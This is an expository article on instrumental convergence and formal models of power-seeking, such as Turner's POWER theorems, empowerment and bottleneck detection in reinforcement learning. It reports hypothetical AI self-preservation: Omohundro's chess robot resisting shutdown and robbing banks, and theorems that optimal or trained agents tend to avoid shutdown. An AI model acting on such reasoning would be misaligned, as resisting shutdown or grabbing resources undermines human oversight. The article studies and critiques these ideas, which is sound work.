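# Hub and Bottleneck States as Formal Models of Money, Compute and Influence

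## Goals, means and maps of possible states

People with unrelated aims often want the same things along the way. Savings would help someone who hopes to open a bakery, sail around the world, or look after a parent at home. A university degree is similarly useful across many careers. Most people want savings or a degree for what it lets them do next rather than for its own sake, and they can want it before they have decided what to do next.

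Philosophers call the bakery a final goal and the savings an instrumental one. The pattern interests researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) because it seems to let them predict something about machines whose final goals nobody knows. They reason that such a machine, whatever its goal, will probably have a use for money, computing power ("compute") and influence over people. Some researchers have tried to formalize this argument mathematically by modeling the world as a map of possible states and looking for positions that serve many goals. A *hub state* is a position from which an agent can reach unusually many separate outcomes. A *bottleneck state* is one that all or most paths to many outcomes must cross.

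### The instrumental convergence thesis

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue some of the same means. Omohundro (2007) gave an early version in *The Basic AI Drives*, published in a conference volume in 2008. Omohundro predicted that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". These include self-protection and the acquisition of resources.

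The usual example is a robot that values nothing except winning at chess. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, gave a one-step argument for self-protection: a robot that is switched off plays no chess, so a robot that wants to play good chess should try to stay on. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, reasoned that the robot needs computers to run its search and could use money for chess books and tutors, so it will form subgoals of getting more of both. Nothing in its goal counts against theft, so Omohundro expects it to break into computers and rob banks. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, had earlier listed the basic resources as space, time, free energy and matter. That list omits money, which helps the robot only because booksellers and tutors accept it.

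Later writers tend to quote the philosopher Bostrom's (2012) wording in *The Superintelligent Will*. Bostrom argued that some instrumental values are convergent because attaining them would raise an agent's chances of achieving very many final goals in very many situations, and that they are therefore "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. Most people have no drive to file a tax return, but they file one because the trouble from not filing would interfere with nearly everything else they want.

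Bostrom was more guarded about resources than the short version of the thesis suggests. A resource's value depends on what the available technology can do with it, and an agent that arrives late among strong competitors may find nothing left to claim. But a modest goal does not guarantee modest resource use. An agent whose only aim is to make 32 paperclips could keep using resources forever to check that there really are 32, provided the checking did not sacrifice anything it cared about.

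In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher Thorstad (2026) points out that Bostrom's sentence combines two claims. The first, which Thorstad calls Goal Realization, is that certain things would help with a wide range of goals. The second, Goal Pursuit, is that a wide range of agents will probably pursue those things. Money would help with many of Thorstad's own goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even if sure of getting away with it, because Thorstad also cares about the welfare of others, fairness and the rule of law. The chess robot robs the bank because it cares about nothing besides its goal. Money is useful to both, so we cannot infer from its usefulness how much a future AI system will care about besides the goal the money would serve.

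The thesis matters for AI risk because it would make a dangerous tendency the default. Thorstad sets out an argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith that consists of six claims, starting with the feasibility of powerful AI agents by 2070 and ending with an existential catastrophe. Convergence supports two of these claims. One is that safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to deploy, since it is hard to find useful goals for which power would be worthless. The other is that some of the unsafe systems will seek power over humans. Thorstad objects that the argument needs a much stronger claim than either of Bostrom's, namely that many agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity.

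Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, likewise argues that getting from convergence to catastrophe takes two further large premises. The first is that developers will find it hard to be confident, before release, that they have trained the tendency out of a system. The second is that a system with superhuman abilities that values power as a means would be a catastrophic danger. Tarsney is unsure how much weight the whole argument deserves, and aims to partly vindicate only the premise that power is a convergent goal. The formal models also address that premise.

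### States, actions and rewards

Most of the mathematics uses one kind of model, the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of states, actions, and rules for which state follows which when the agent acts. For example, suppose a traveller at home in a country town is about to move away for good. The two actions at home are to walk to the next village and settle there, or to take the train to the airport. From the airport, the traveller can fly to Lisbon, Oslo or Cairo and settle there. The map has six states, with an arrow wherever an action leads from one to another.

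For each state and action, the model gives a probability for every possible next state, so a flight to Oslo might arrive nine times in ten and otherwise turn back. These probabilities must not depend on how the agent reached its current state. This is the Markov property, and it makes the state "a sufficient summary of the past", in the words of *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). So if boarding depends on having the fare, "at the airport" is too coarse to be a state, and the modeller needs at least two states, one with the fare and one without. Money therefore enters such a map as a feature of states rather than as a separate location.

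The agent must also know which state it is in. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024), a book-length overview of sequential decision-making methods, presents the MDP as a simplification of a more general model in which the agent sees only observations and has to infer the state from them.

A *reward function* assigns a number to each state and represents the agent's goal. Suppose the traveller gets 6 per step in the village, 10 in Oslo and 0 everywhere else. Another traveller might get the 10 in Cairo instead, but both would have the same map. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) start from a "rewardless MDP", a map with no goal attached, and ask how the best course of action changes as the reward function varies.

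The reward function must include everything the agent cares about. Thorstad's scruples about robbing a bank, for example, would appear as low rewards for the states that follow a robbery. An optimal agent in the model therefore pursues whatever is useful to it on balance, which mostly closes the gap between Goal Realization and Goal Pursuit. The gap returns when we ask which reward functions resemble the goals of real systems.

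The *discount rate*, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. An agent that passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on collects a total of

R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

The village is one step from home, and Oslo is two, via the airport. At γ = 0.5 the village is worth 6 × (0.5 + 0.25 + …) = 6, while Oslo, where the rewards start a step later, is worth 10 × (0.25 + 0.125 + …) = 5. At γ = 0.9 the village is worth 54 and Oslo 81. The two are equal at γ = 0.6, and a more patient traveller, with a higher γ, goes to the airport.

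A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in every state. An *optimal policy* gains the most reward under the given reward function and discount rate. The patient traveller's optimal policy is to take the train from home and, at the airport, board the flight to Oslo. An MDP with finitely many states and γ below 1 always has a policy that is optimal from every state and involves no randomness.

An *outcome* is where the agent ends up for good, either a final state or a repeating cycle. Settling in the village is an outcome. Commuting forever between Lisbon and Oslo would be another if the map had flights between them. Shutdown is also an outcome, and Turner and colleagues note that models often represent it as a terminal state, where every action leads back to the same state. In these terms, Omohundro's point about the chess robot is that once it is switched off, it can reach no other state.

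### Hubs and bottlenecks

On the traveller's map, the airport leads to three of the four outcomes and the village to one, so the airport is a hub in the informal sense, compared with the other places the traveller could go next. Home still leads to all four outcomes, and no move can add to them, since any outcome reachable after a step was already reachable before it. An agent that keeps its options open is therefore giving up fewer of them than it might have. Turner and colleagues also treat power-seeking as relative, and their measure POWER quantifies the comparison as roughly the average, over many reward functions, of the best an agent can do from a given state.

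An airport with flights to Lisbon, Oslo and Cairo is a hub because it leads to many outcomes. If it is the only airport, it is also a bottleneck, because every path to those cities goes through it. If a second airport opens with the same flights, the first is still a hub but no longer a bottleneck, because travellers can skip it and still reach every city. The only bridge to an island is a bottleneck even if it leads to far fewer destinations than the airport does, because anyone who wants anything on the island must cross it.

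One can test whether a state is a hub by counting the outcomes reachable from it, and whether it is a bottleneck by deleting it from the map and counting the outcomes that become unreachable. Network researchers use a graded measure related to the second count, called betweenness, which is the share of shortest paths between pairs of points that run through a given point.

Hubs and bottlenecks also support different predictions. Travellers with different destinations will converge on using an airport, but which one may depend on train times. Everyone going to the island will use the same bridge, so whoever controls it can charge them.

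### Where money comes in

People readily count money among such positions, and Turner and colleagues use the phrase "money is power" to illustrate what they mean by power, the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. None of their theorems mentions money. The theorems apply to MDPs with certain symmetries, for example where one branch of the map contains a copy of another branch and more. In such maps, keeping the wider range of options is optimal for most reward functions. They mention accumulating resources only in their discussion, as a conjecture about far-sighted agents. They also caution that many real tasks hide part of the state from the agent, that learned policies are rarely optimal, and that their results do not prove that superintelligent AI agents will seek power.

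Tarsney, who uses decision trees instead of MDPs, connects the formal idea to resources more directly. Tarsney's examples of all-purpose resources are money, energy and compute, which could make an agent more effective at whatever it sets out to do. Tarsney concedes that this involves "quite a bit of idealization". Savings, for example, don't help someone who wants to live in voluntary poverty, and they can't buy anything where nobody accepts the currency.

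A theorem about a model cannot by itself establish whether money, compute and influence occupy hub or bottleneck positions. Applying the model to a real bank account is an analogy that needs its own support, and only observation can show what AI agents do when they have the chance to gather money or compute.

Whether a state is a bottleneck can also depend on the state grouping, which is the modeller's choice of which differences to record. On a map with two airports, neither is a bottleneck. Merging them into a single state, "at an airport", creates one, even though the airports themselves have not changed. The same applies to money. Savings, a credit line and a generous relative are three substitutes when the map keeps them separate, but grouping them as "having money" creates a bottleneck for every purchase.

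## Hub states: positions from which many outcomes can be reached

The simplest results about hubs apply to the traveller's map, where the choice at home is between the village (D) and the airport (H), which leads to three cities (A, B and C). If we know the map but not what the traveller wants, we can describe the airport's value with two numbers, the chance that going there is the right move and how well the traveller can expect to do after arriving.

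### A fork with four outcomes

Suppose the rewards of A, B, C and D are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the agent is so far-sighted that only its final destination matters. It will head for the outcome with the highest reward. Each of the four is equally likely to have the highest, so going to D is optimal with probability 1/4, and going to H is optimal with probability 3/4.

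A less patient agent also cares about the step it spends at H. If H has a random reward drawn from the same distribution, the probability that the agent chooses H is 1/2 + γ/4. An agent that looks only one step ahead compares just the rewards at H and D, so it is equally likely to choose either. The advantage of H grows as the agent gives more weight to later rewards.

The same counting works on larger maps. *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, a blog post in which Turner explains the theory informally, applies this counting to a tic-tac-toe position where one move leaves five final boards reachable and every other move ends the game. For a far-sighted player with random rewards on the final boards, the move that prolongs the game is optimal half the time, and each other move is optimal a tenth of the time.

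The second number is an average reward. An agent at D has no choice left and gets D's reward, which averages 1/2. An agent at H takes the largest of three rewards. That largest reward is below x only when all three are, which has probability x³, so its density is 3x² and its average is

∫₀¹ x · 3x² dx = 3/4.

The two values of 3/4 agree only because the rewards are uniform. A uniform reward for D falls below a number m with probability m, so the chance that D loses to the best of the three equals the average of that best. Under other distributions, the two values can differ. If we square every reward, the ranking stays the same, so H is still optimal with probability 3/4, but the averages drop to 3/5 at H and 1/3 at D.

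### POWER as an average over goals

Turner and colleagues extend this calculation to any finite map using *visit distributions*. A visit distribution lists how often an agent that starts in a given state and follows a given policy will be in each state, where a visit t steps ahead counts as γᵗ. If the traveller goes from home to H and settles in A, the list has 1 for home, γ for H and γ²/(1−γ) for A. The policy's value is the sum of each entry multiplied by that state's reward. The set of visit distributions available from a state is a precise version of the agent's options there, and it has three members at H and one at D.

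POWER averages the best of these options over reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V*(s, γ) is the largest total discounted reward an agent can collect from state s, R(s) is the reward of s itself, and E is the average over reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and cannot change that reward. The factor in front keeps the result bounded, since total reward grows without limit as γ approaches 1.

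At H, the agent's best possible return is R(H) plus γ/(1−γ) times the largest of the three rewards. Subtracting R(H) and multiplying by (1−γ)/γ leaves the largest reward, which averages 3/4. The same steps at D give an average of 1/2. Both figures hold at every discount rate. For a far-sighted agent, Home has more POWER than H, at 4/5, which is the average of the largest of four draws. Power-seeking is relative, and one action seeks more POWER than another if the states it leads to have more POWER on average.

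*Empowerment*, an older measure introduced by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv and later surveyed by Salge and colleagues, is meant to capture the same intuition without rewards. It is the largest amount of information that an agent's actions can carry about what it will observe n steps later. When nothing is random and the agent sees the full state, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can be in after n steps. For one step, it is log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, at H, which leads to three states, and 0 bits at D, which leads to one. Both measures rank H above D.

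Turner and colleagues object that measuring empowerment requires choosing a number of steps, n, and that the result can depend on the choice. Suppose an agent in a corridor can step into either of two side rooms, and each leads only back to the corridor. After an odd number of steps it can be in either room, and after an even number it can only be in the corridor. Its empowerment in the corridor therefore alternates between 1 bit and 0 bits as n increases and never converges, whereas POWER converges as γ approaches 1.

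Turner and colleagues also object that counting end states ignores control over the route. Suppose a traveller spends one night in one of two towns and then settles in one of two cities. On one railway map each town has a line to a different city, and on another each town has lines to both. On either map the traveller can reach two places after any given number of steps, so empowerment is the same. But on the second map the traveller can choose the better town and still reach the better city. With uniform rewards and γ = 0.5, POWER at the start is about 0.62 on the first map and 0.67 on the second. They accept that empowerment could be repaired, perhaps by measuring information about whole paths instead of end points.

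Empowerment still has one advantage over POWER: it needs no assumption about which goals are likely, while POWER depends heavily on that assumption. For example, if D is the only state with any reward, D has the maximum possible POWER and the airport has none.

### What "most reward functions" means

To avoid this problem, Turner and colleagues compare each reward function with its permutations, which keep the same list of rewards but change which state gets which. For example, the rewards 10, 6, 3 and 0 can be assigned to A, B, C and D in 24 ways. This count leaves out the rewards at Home and H because a far-sighted agent ignores them. D gets the 10 in six of the 24 cases, and going to H is optimal in the other 18.

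Turner and colleagues describe this as a vote among the permutations. A claim holds for "most" reward functions if, for every starting list of rewards, at least as many permutations strictly favour it as strictly oppose it. Ties count for neither side. For example, the rewards 10, 10, 10 and 0 can be assigned in four different ways. Three are ties because D and the best city are equally good, and the fourth favours H because D has the 0. The definition also covers probability distributions over reward functions, which permute in the same way.

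Swapping two rewards is enough to prove that H cannot lose. In any assignment where D beats A, B and C, swapping the rewards of D and A gives A the reward that made D the best, so going to H becomes optimal. Repeating the swap restores the original assignment, so two different assignments never turn into the same one. Each vote for D is therefore paired with a different vote for H, and H gets at least half of the votes cast. The argument does not require rewards to be uniform or independent.

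One swap guarantees only that H does not lose. The margin is three to one because there are three possible swaps, one each with A, B and C. Turner and colleagues left open whether a large number of swaps always means a stronger tendency. Turner's doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), includes the earlier results and reports lower bounds of this kind, with a larger share of settings leading to power-seeking when more power is at stake.

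### The theorems

The general results replace the single swap with a condition on the map. One set of visit distributions *contains a copy* of another if swapping some pairs of states, and leaving the rest unchanged, turns every member of the second set into a member of the first. Roughly, anything the agent can do from the position with fewer options, it can also do from the one with more, using different states.

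By Proposition 6.6, if the visit distributions available at one state contain a copy of those at another, the first state has at least as much POWER as the second for most reward functions, at every discount rate. The copy may leave out visit distributions that are not the single best choice under any reward function. Proposition 6.9 compares two actions. Under conditions on what the agent can reach afterwards, the action that keeps more options open seeks more POWER for most reward functions and is more often optimal.

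The matching has to be exact, and in the four-outcome example it isn't. An agent that goes to D starts collecting D's reward one step earlier than an agent that goes through H can collect anything from A, B or C. No exchange of states removes that difference in timing, so neither proposition covers the example. Both propositions cover it if we add a waiting room between home and D. We can then exchange the waiting room with H, and D with A. Everything the agent can do through the waiting room then has a counterpart through H, so H wins the vote at every discount rate.

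Theorem 6.13 avoids the timing problem because it applies only to agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future. Such an agent cares about the share of time it spends in each state in the long run. Someone who settles in A spends all their time there, and someone who commutes forever between two cities spends half in each. Suppose one set of these long-run patterns contains a copy of another, and no other pattern worth choosing shares a state with either set. Then, for most reward functions, the agent does at least as well by ending up in the larger set. The original example meets these conditions, because exchanging D with A turns "always in D" into "always in A".

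The result about shutdown is a special case. If an agent could remain forever in any of several states, then for most reward functions it will not end up remaining in any particular one of them, though it may pass through it. In an example from Turner and colleagues, a robot that could idle in the middle of a room will tend not to stay at that spot but may well cross it. An agent cannot pass through a terminal state such as shutdown, so it tends to avoid shutdown altogether. The same reasoning applies to Pac-Man when a ghost is about to catch the player. One direction leads to a single "game over" state and the others to thousands of possible futures, so most reward functions favour staying alive, including many unrelated to the usual score.

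### Which maps the theorems leave out

Critics have said that the theorems do not apply to random environments, maps with loops or states with reversible actions. The paper's conditions confirm a weaker version of each criticism.

The theorems allow randomness, but the probabilities must match too. Suppose the path to D works nine times in ten and otherwise strands the agent in a fifth place for good. To contain a copy, the branch through H would need an option with the same nine-to-one split, and three reliable flights do not provide one. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular randomness makes their condition hard to satisfy. In their own Pac-Man example, if a ghost moved at random and each final screen recorded where the ghost was, the player could not be sure of reaching any particular screen, and the result about shutdown would no longer apply as it stands.

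The paper's main worked example has several loops, so loops are not a problem in themselves, but a loop can be copied only onto a loop of the same kind. If D is replaced with a pair of villages between which the agent has to alternate forever, Theorem 6.13 does not apply, because none of the three cities lets the agent split its time equally between two states. However, with uniform rewards, the probability that H is optimal rises to 13/16, because the average of two random rewards is seldom very high. H does not lose the vote either, because the villages can win only when one of them has the highest of the five rewards, which happens in two fifths of the permutations if that reward is unique. The theorem's conditions are therefore sufficient but not necessary for a map to favour its hub.

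Reversible actions can violate the conditions of Proposition 6.9. Its conclusion about POWER requires that the agent cannot return to the starting state after taking the action that leaves fewer options. Its conclusion about optimality requires that no third action from the start leads to any state the agent can reach through the two being compared. A return route usually violates this second requirement, because an agent that can go back to the start can also reach whatever a third action leads to. If only two actions are available at the start, this requirement is met automatically, and the proposition can apply even if the traveller can come home from the airport.

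The exclusion matters for resources, since people who spend money can often earn it back. It also makes sense, because a move that the agent can quickly undo changes little about what it can do later. A separate result limits how much POWER can differ between two states when the agent can move from either to the other in one step. The theorems are most useful for choices that the agent cannot undo.

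### When the state with more POWER is a detour

When the conditions fail, the conclusion can also reverse. For example, a driver at the first of five parking spaces on a one-way street wants to park for good and assigns the spaces independent uniform rewards. Waiting at the first space keeps all five available and gives a far-sighted driver POWER 5/6. Driving on leaves four spaces and POWER 4/5. But driving on is optimal with probability 4/5, because it is optimal unless the first space is the best. A driver who always took the action with more POWER would never leave the first space, even if a later one was better.

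*Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* makes the same point about money. Consumers gather money to spend it rather than accumulate it forever, and they give up options when they spend it.

Turner and colleagues prove in an appendix that an action can seek more POWER and still be optimal less often. In their example, POWER is 3/4 after one action and 2/3 after the other, yet the first is optimal for only 1/3 of reward functions. *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence* gives an everyday example with the same structure, credited to Rohin Shah, one of Turner's coauthors. A school-leaver can go to college and then enter one of two careers, or go to trade school first, which leads to a third career and also leaves college open for later.

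If the school-leaver can stay in the trade, trade school gives access to all three careers, and the best of three uniform rewards averages 3/4. College gives access to two, and the best of two averages 2/3, so trade school is the better hub. But it is worth the time only to someone whose best career is the trade, which is one case in three. Everyone else should go straight to college.

The post concludes that there can be no general theorem that agents seek out the future states with the most resources or power. What an agent should do depends on where it starts. The two measures agree at a fork if its branches lead to separate outcomes and one branch contains a copy of the other. In the trade-school story, the branches overlap because both lead to college. Building up large savings can be a detour in the same way. Large savings make more lives possible than an ordinary income does, but someone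 with an inexpensive goal they can start on today has no reason to spend ten years getting rich first.

Resources are also hard to represent in these models. In a review published under the introductory post, John Wentworth pointed out, and Turner agreed, that the state of an MDP describes the whole world as a single block with no parts. The model therefore cannot easily express that an agent controls one thing and not another, or that two agents want the same resource.

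### From optimal agents to trained ones

These results all concern agents that act optimally, which trained systems rarely do, but the swapping argument also works under a much weaker assumption. Suppose an agent chooses among the four outcomes by a procedure with adjustable settings, such as the rewards used to train it, and that whenever some settings make it choose D, permuting them makes it choose A, B or C instead. Then every setting that leads to D still has partners that lead to H, however crude the procedure is. Turner calls such procedures *retargetable* and, in work with Prasad Tadepalli, extends the theorems to a wide range of them. The argument does not apply to a machine that goes to D whatever its settings, because that machine is not retargetable. Useful training methods often are retargetable, because developers want to use the same method for different tasks.

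Retargetability removes the assumption of optimal behaviour, but the result is still a count of settings. Thorstad argues that such counts have little bearing on what an agent will do, because an agent acts on the values it has. An agent that values shutdown most will favour shutdown, even though most permutations of its values would favour something else. The count is relevant only if one also assumes that the agent could easily have ended up with the permuted values.

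Thorstad illustrates why that may be false with a choice between helping an old lady across the street, which Thorstad values at 1, and robbing her, at −100. Adding blackmail at −150 and murder at −500 gives four options, three of them crimes. By the same arithmetic as before, 18 of the 24 permutations of these values favour a crime. But the extra crimes do not make Thorstad more likely to have become a criminal, because upbringing does not assign values by random permutation. Thorstad expects the same of a capable AI system trained in reasonably well-chosen environments, even if its training and its capacity to learn values are imperfect. Permutation counts would also favour a large enough region of harmless, interchangeable states, which Thorstad calls Dreamland.

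The objection holds against anyone who reads the vote as a forecast. Suppose training produces an agent that prefers D with probability 0.9. Going to H is then optimal with probability 0.1, however many outcomes H leads to. Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this, noting that some permutations are more likely than others in practice and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They respond that it may be hard to find a reward function that does not reward harmful power-seeking.

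A better reply counts only the possibilities that training leaves open. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) consider only goals that fit the rewards an agent received in training, and assume that the agent learns one of these. They then put the agent in a new situation where it can accept or avoid shutdown, and prove under simplifying assumptions that it will probably avoid it. This answers Thorstad's example to the extent that training has settled the agent's values, because they hold those values fixed and permute rewards only in situations on which the training rewards have no bearing.

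The reply works to the extent that trained systems are undecided about such situations. Thorstad doubts that they are, arguing that values learned across a broad range of cases carry over to new ones, as they do in people. For example, a person who has never had the opportunity to blackmail anyone may still object to it. Theorems about maps can't establish how far learned values carry over in AI systems, because that depends on training.

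Turner has since become sceptical for a related reason. In a note added to the introductory post in May 2023, Turner describes the post as correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment". The post treats the reward function as the agent's goal, whereas Turner now thinks reward is a signal that shapes a system during training and need not become the system's goal. On that view, the 3/4 in the four-outcome example is still correct for the map and the assumed spread of rewards, but using it to predict what a trained agent will do requires separate evidence that the agent's goals are spread in a similar way.

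## Bottleneck states: positions that many paths must cross

The standard example of a bottleneck is a doorway. Suppose one doorway cell joins two square rooms of nine cells each, opening onto the middle cell of the facing side in each room. An agent can move one cell up, down, left or right, or stay where it is. From any cell in the first room, the agent can reach 18 other cells: eight in the same room, the doorway, and nine in the second room. It can reach those last nine only through the doorway.

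A bottleneck gives agents with different goals a reason to head for the same place. If the rewards of the 19 cells are independent draws from one distribution and the agent is far-sighted, its best cell lies in the second room with probability 9/19. If it starts in the first room, it then has to cross the doorway to reach any of those nine cells. Turner and colleagues cite early work on finding such places, which they call "convergently instrumental bottleneck states".

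### A strict test and a graded one

In the strict sense, a state is a bottleneck for a given start and goal if every path between them passes through it. For a trip from one room to the other, the doorway is a bottleneck, and so is the cell on each side of it, because the doorway has no other neighbours. The centre cell of a room is not a bottleneck, because the agent can walk around it.

Freeman proposed the graded measure, betweenness, in 1977 for social networks, where it picks out people placed to act as brokers between others. For a point v,

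b(v) = Σ σₛₜ(v) / σₛₜ

The sum is over all pairs of other points s and t, where σₛₜ is the number of shortest paths from s to t and σₛₜ(v) is the number of those that pass through v. Dividing the sum by the number of pairs turns it into a share.

The two-room map has 18 cells besides the doorway, which form 153 pairs. In 81 of these pairs, the cells are in different rooms, so every path between them crosses the doorway. In the other 72, the cells are in the same room, and no shortest path between them crosses it. The doorway's betweenness is therefore 81/153, or about 0.53.

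The two cells beside the doorway score slightly higher, at 85/153, or about 0.56. Each lies on every path from the other eight cells of its room to the ten cells beyond, which accounts for 80 pairs. Some shortest paths within its room also pass through it, adding 5 to the sum. *Skill characterization based on betweenness* (Şimşek and Barto, 2008) reports the same pattern in a larger two-room grid.

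The centre cell of a room has a betweenness score of 44/153, or about 0.29, although no trip between other cells requires it. Betweenness counts only the most direct routes, and many of them cross the centre. A cell in front of a one-cell cupboard can score low because few pairs of cells depend on it, yet it is a strict bottleneck for anyone who wants something in the cupboard. A high score is therefore evidence that agents taking the shortest routes often cross a cell, but only the deletion test can establish that they have no alternative.

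### Doorways as subgoals

Computer scientists became interested in bottlenecks because identifying them can speed up reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. If the only reward is in the second room, an agent that starts out moving more or less at random will spend most of its early effort wandering around the first. A ready-made routine for reaching the doorway would help with this goal and any other in the second room. Researchers call such a routine an *option*. It consists of the states where the agent may start it, a policy to follow, and a condition for stopping. Finding the doorways is difficult when nobody has labelled them.

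McGovern and Barto's 2001 method compares successful and failed attempts at a task. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of the field by Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, gives the scoring rule. For each state, the method multiplies together the probabilities that the state appears in each successful attempt and the probabilities that it is absent from each failed one. States that score above a threshold become subgoals. The agent must therefore solve the task several times before the method can help. Şimşek and Barto add that the method misses every bottleneck that isn't on the way to the current goal.

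*Q-Cut* (Menache, Mannor and Shimkin, 2002) finds bottlenecks from the map instead of the record of successes. Its agent stores each state it visits as a node and each move as a link. The capacity of a link from i to j is the fraction of visits to i after which the agent moved to j. The algorithm then picks a source, such as a state near the start, and a target, such as the goal, and finds the set of links with the smallest total capacity whose removal separates the two.

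Some cuts cross few links but are useless, such as one that isolates a single corner. Menache and colleagues therefore score a cut by multiplying the number of states on its two sides and dividing by the number of links across it. In the two-room example, a cut at the doorway separates nine cells from ten and crosses one link, so it scores 90. A cut that isolates a corner separates one cell from 18 and crosses two links, so it scores 9. If the score is high enough, the agent learns an option for reaching the states just across the cut.

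Menache and colleagues tested this on two-room mazes in which moves succeeded nine times in ten and only the goal gave a reward. They compared it with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action in each state, and averaged the results over 50 runs. The agent with options improved noticeably within two or three episodes, where an episode is one trip to the goal. McGovern and Barto's method had taken about 25 episodes to improve performance significantly on the same one-passage maze. In a six-room maze, a version that reapplies the cut within each region found its first bottleneck halfway through the first episode on average, before the agent had located the goal.

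Şimşek and Barto's method uses states as subgoals if their betweenness is at least as high as that of all their immediate neighbours. It can also weight pairs of states differently depending on the rewards. They compared an agent that had only the basic moves with one that also had options for reaching the subgoals and one that had the same number of options for reaching randomly chosen states. The agents faced 100 tasks with random goals in each of three environments. The betweenness options substantially reduced the number of steps. Random options sometimes helped too, but much less, so most of the gain came from the choice of subgoals.

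Two of the environments are useful for thinking about resources because their bottlenecks are situations rather than places. In Playroom, an agent handles a ball, a bell, a light switch and a music button, which works only when the light is on. Betweenness peaks where the agent is about to change the light, the music or the mood of a toy monkey. In Tic-Tac-Toe, it is highest at a board position from which the player can set up two threats at once. A third environment is a map with no walls that matter, but the penalty for leaving some squares is a hundred times that for leaving others. Low-penalty gaps between high-penalty squares behave like doorways, and methods that use only the connections between states miss these gaps.

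In all these experiments, the designers told the agent to treat bottlenecks as subgoals. The results are evidence that a bottleneck is worth learning to reach when goals vary, but not that an agent will seek one out without being told to.

### Methods for larger environments

Both the cut and the betweenness score need an explicit graph of the environment. *Discovering Temporal Structure* gives this as the reason bottleneck methods struggle in large or continuous environments, where an agent may never see exactly the same state twice. It describes spectral methods as a more scalable alternative. These methods extract the large-scale shape of a map from a matrix called the graph Laplacian. Each eigenvector of this matrix assigns a number to every state. In the two-room example, the eigenvector with the second-smallest eigenvalue is positive throughout one room, negative throughout the other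 and zero at the doorway. An option can then reward the agent for moving towards higher numbers, which takes it from one room to the other.

Neural networks can estimate these numbers from experience without being given the graph, and researchers have used these estimates to learn options in Atari games and 3D navigation. Many spectral methods send the agent from one far end of the map to the other, so it crosses the bottleneck on the way instead of aiming for it directly.

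Novelty can also be used to look for bottlenecks without the map. *Going Beyond State-Reaching* (Bagaria, De Mello Koch and Konidaris, 2026) describes an agent that creates a subgoal when it encounters something unusually new, then works out which parts of the image made it new. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, one such subgoal is standing near the skulls with the sword in hand, whatever the score. The agent ended up performing best in all three test environments, ahead of a version that had to match the whole image. Many states share the condition of holding the sword, so the method groups states as it goes. But a novel state is not necessarily one that paths must cross, and some of the subgoals depended on moving enemies that the agent could not control.

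*Topological Necessities* (Shi and Li, 2026) returns to the strict definition. Its method takes recordings of successful attempts, orders the recorded states by distance to the goal, and looks for distances at which the states narrow to a neck. The paper proves that, under assumptions about the sampling and shape of the data, every path to the goal from farther away must cross the neck. Shi and Li extracted necks from recordings of a simple point moving through a maze and gave them, unchanged, to simulated four-legged and humanoid robots. The necks can be reused because a doorway in the maze is a bottleneck for any body that fits through it. On the humanoid, the method scored 96.1 out of 100 overall, the best result among the methods compared.

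"Every path" here means every path that the recordings support. If there were a second door that nobody used, it would be missing from the data, and the theorem would still certify the first door as a bottleneck. Shi and Li also tested changes to the layout. When a change made some of the recordings invalid, performance with the old bottlenecks fell to 7.3, and finding the bottlenecks again from the recordings that were still valid restored it to 92.0.

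*Graph-Enhanced Policy Optimization in LLM Agent Training* (Yuan, Gong and colleagues, 2025) uses betweenness to train language-model agents. The method builds a graph from each batch of attempts, merging observations that have nearly the same meaning. It multiplies each state's betweenness by the state's similarity to the task description, because a central state can be irrelevant to the task. Steps that lead to high-scoring states then count for more in training. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, a small model trained this way succeeded 92.9% of the time, against 72.8% for a common method that credits every step equally. The closest competitor reached 92.1% without betweenness, so the score offers little advantage over the best alternative on that test. The lead over the strongest competitors was larger in web shopping (3.2 percentage points) and search-based question answering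 (3.8 points), both measured with a larger model.

These methods can miss a bottleneck when there are several agents. In *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (2025), a graph-based detector identified a bottleneck clearly with one agent, less confidently with two, and not at all with three or more. This is probably because each state of the system records the positions of all the agents. With three agents, the two-room map has up to 19³, or 6,859, states. The first agent is in the doorway in hundreds of them, so no single state corresponds to the doorway.

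### Why a bottleneck need not have high POWER

It is tempting to assume that a position so many goals require must also score high on POWER, the average over goals of how well an agent can do from a state. Proposition 5.5 of Turner and colleagues rules out any large advantage for an ordinary doorway. Suppose all rewards lie between b and c, and the agent can move from state s to state s′ in one step, and back again in one step, without fail. Then

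|POWER(s, γ) − POWER(s′, γ)| ≤ (c − b)(1 − γ)

With rewards from 0 to 1 and γ = 0.99, the difference is at most 0.01.

The reason is that an agent at s′ can step to s and then do whatever it would have done there, one step late. So its POWER at s′ is at least γ times the POWER of s, plus (1 − γ) times the average reward of s. Rearranging gives

POWER(s) − POWER(s′) ≤ (1 − γ) × (POWER(s) − average reward of s),

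and the last bracket cannot exceed c − b. The same argument works with the two states swapped. If rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, the average reward is 1/2 and the bound halves to 0.005.

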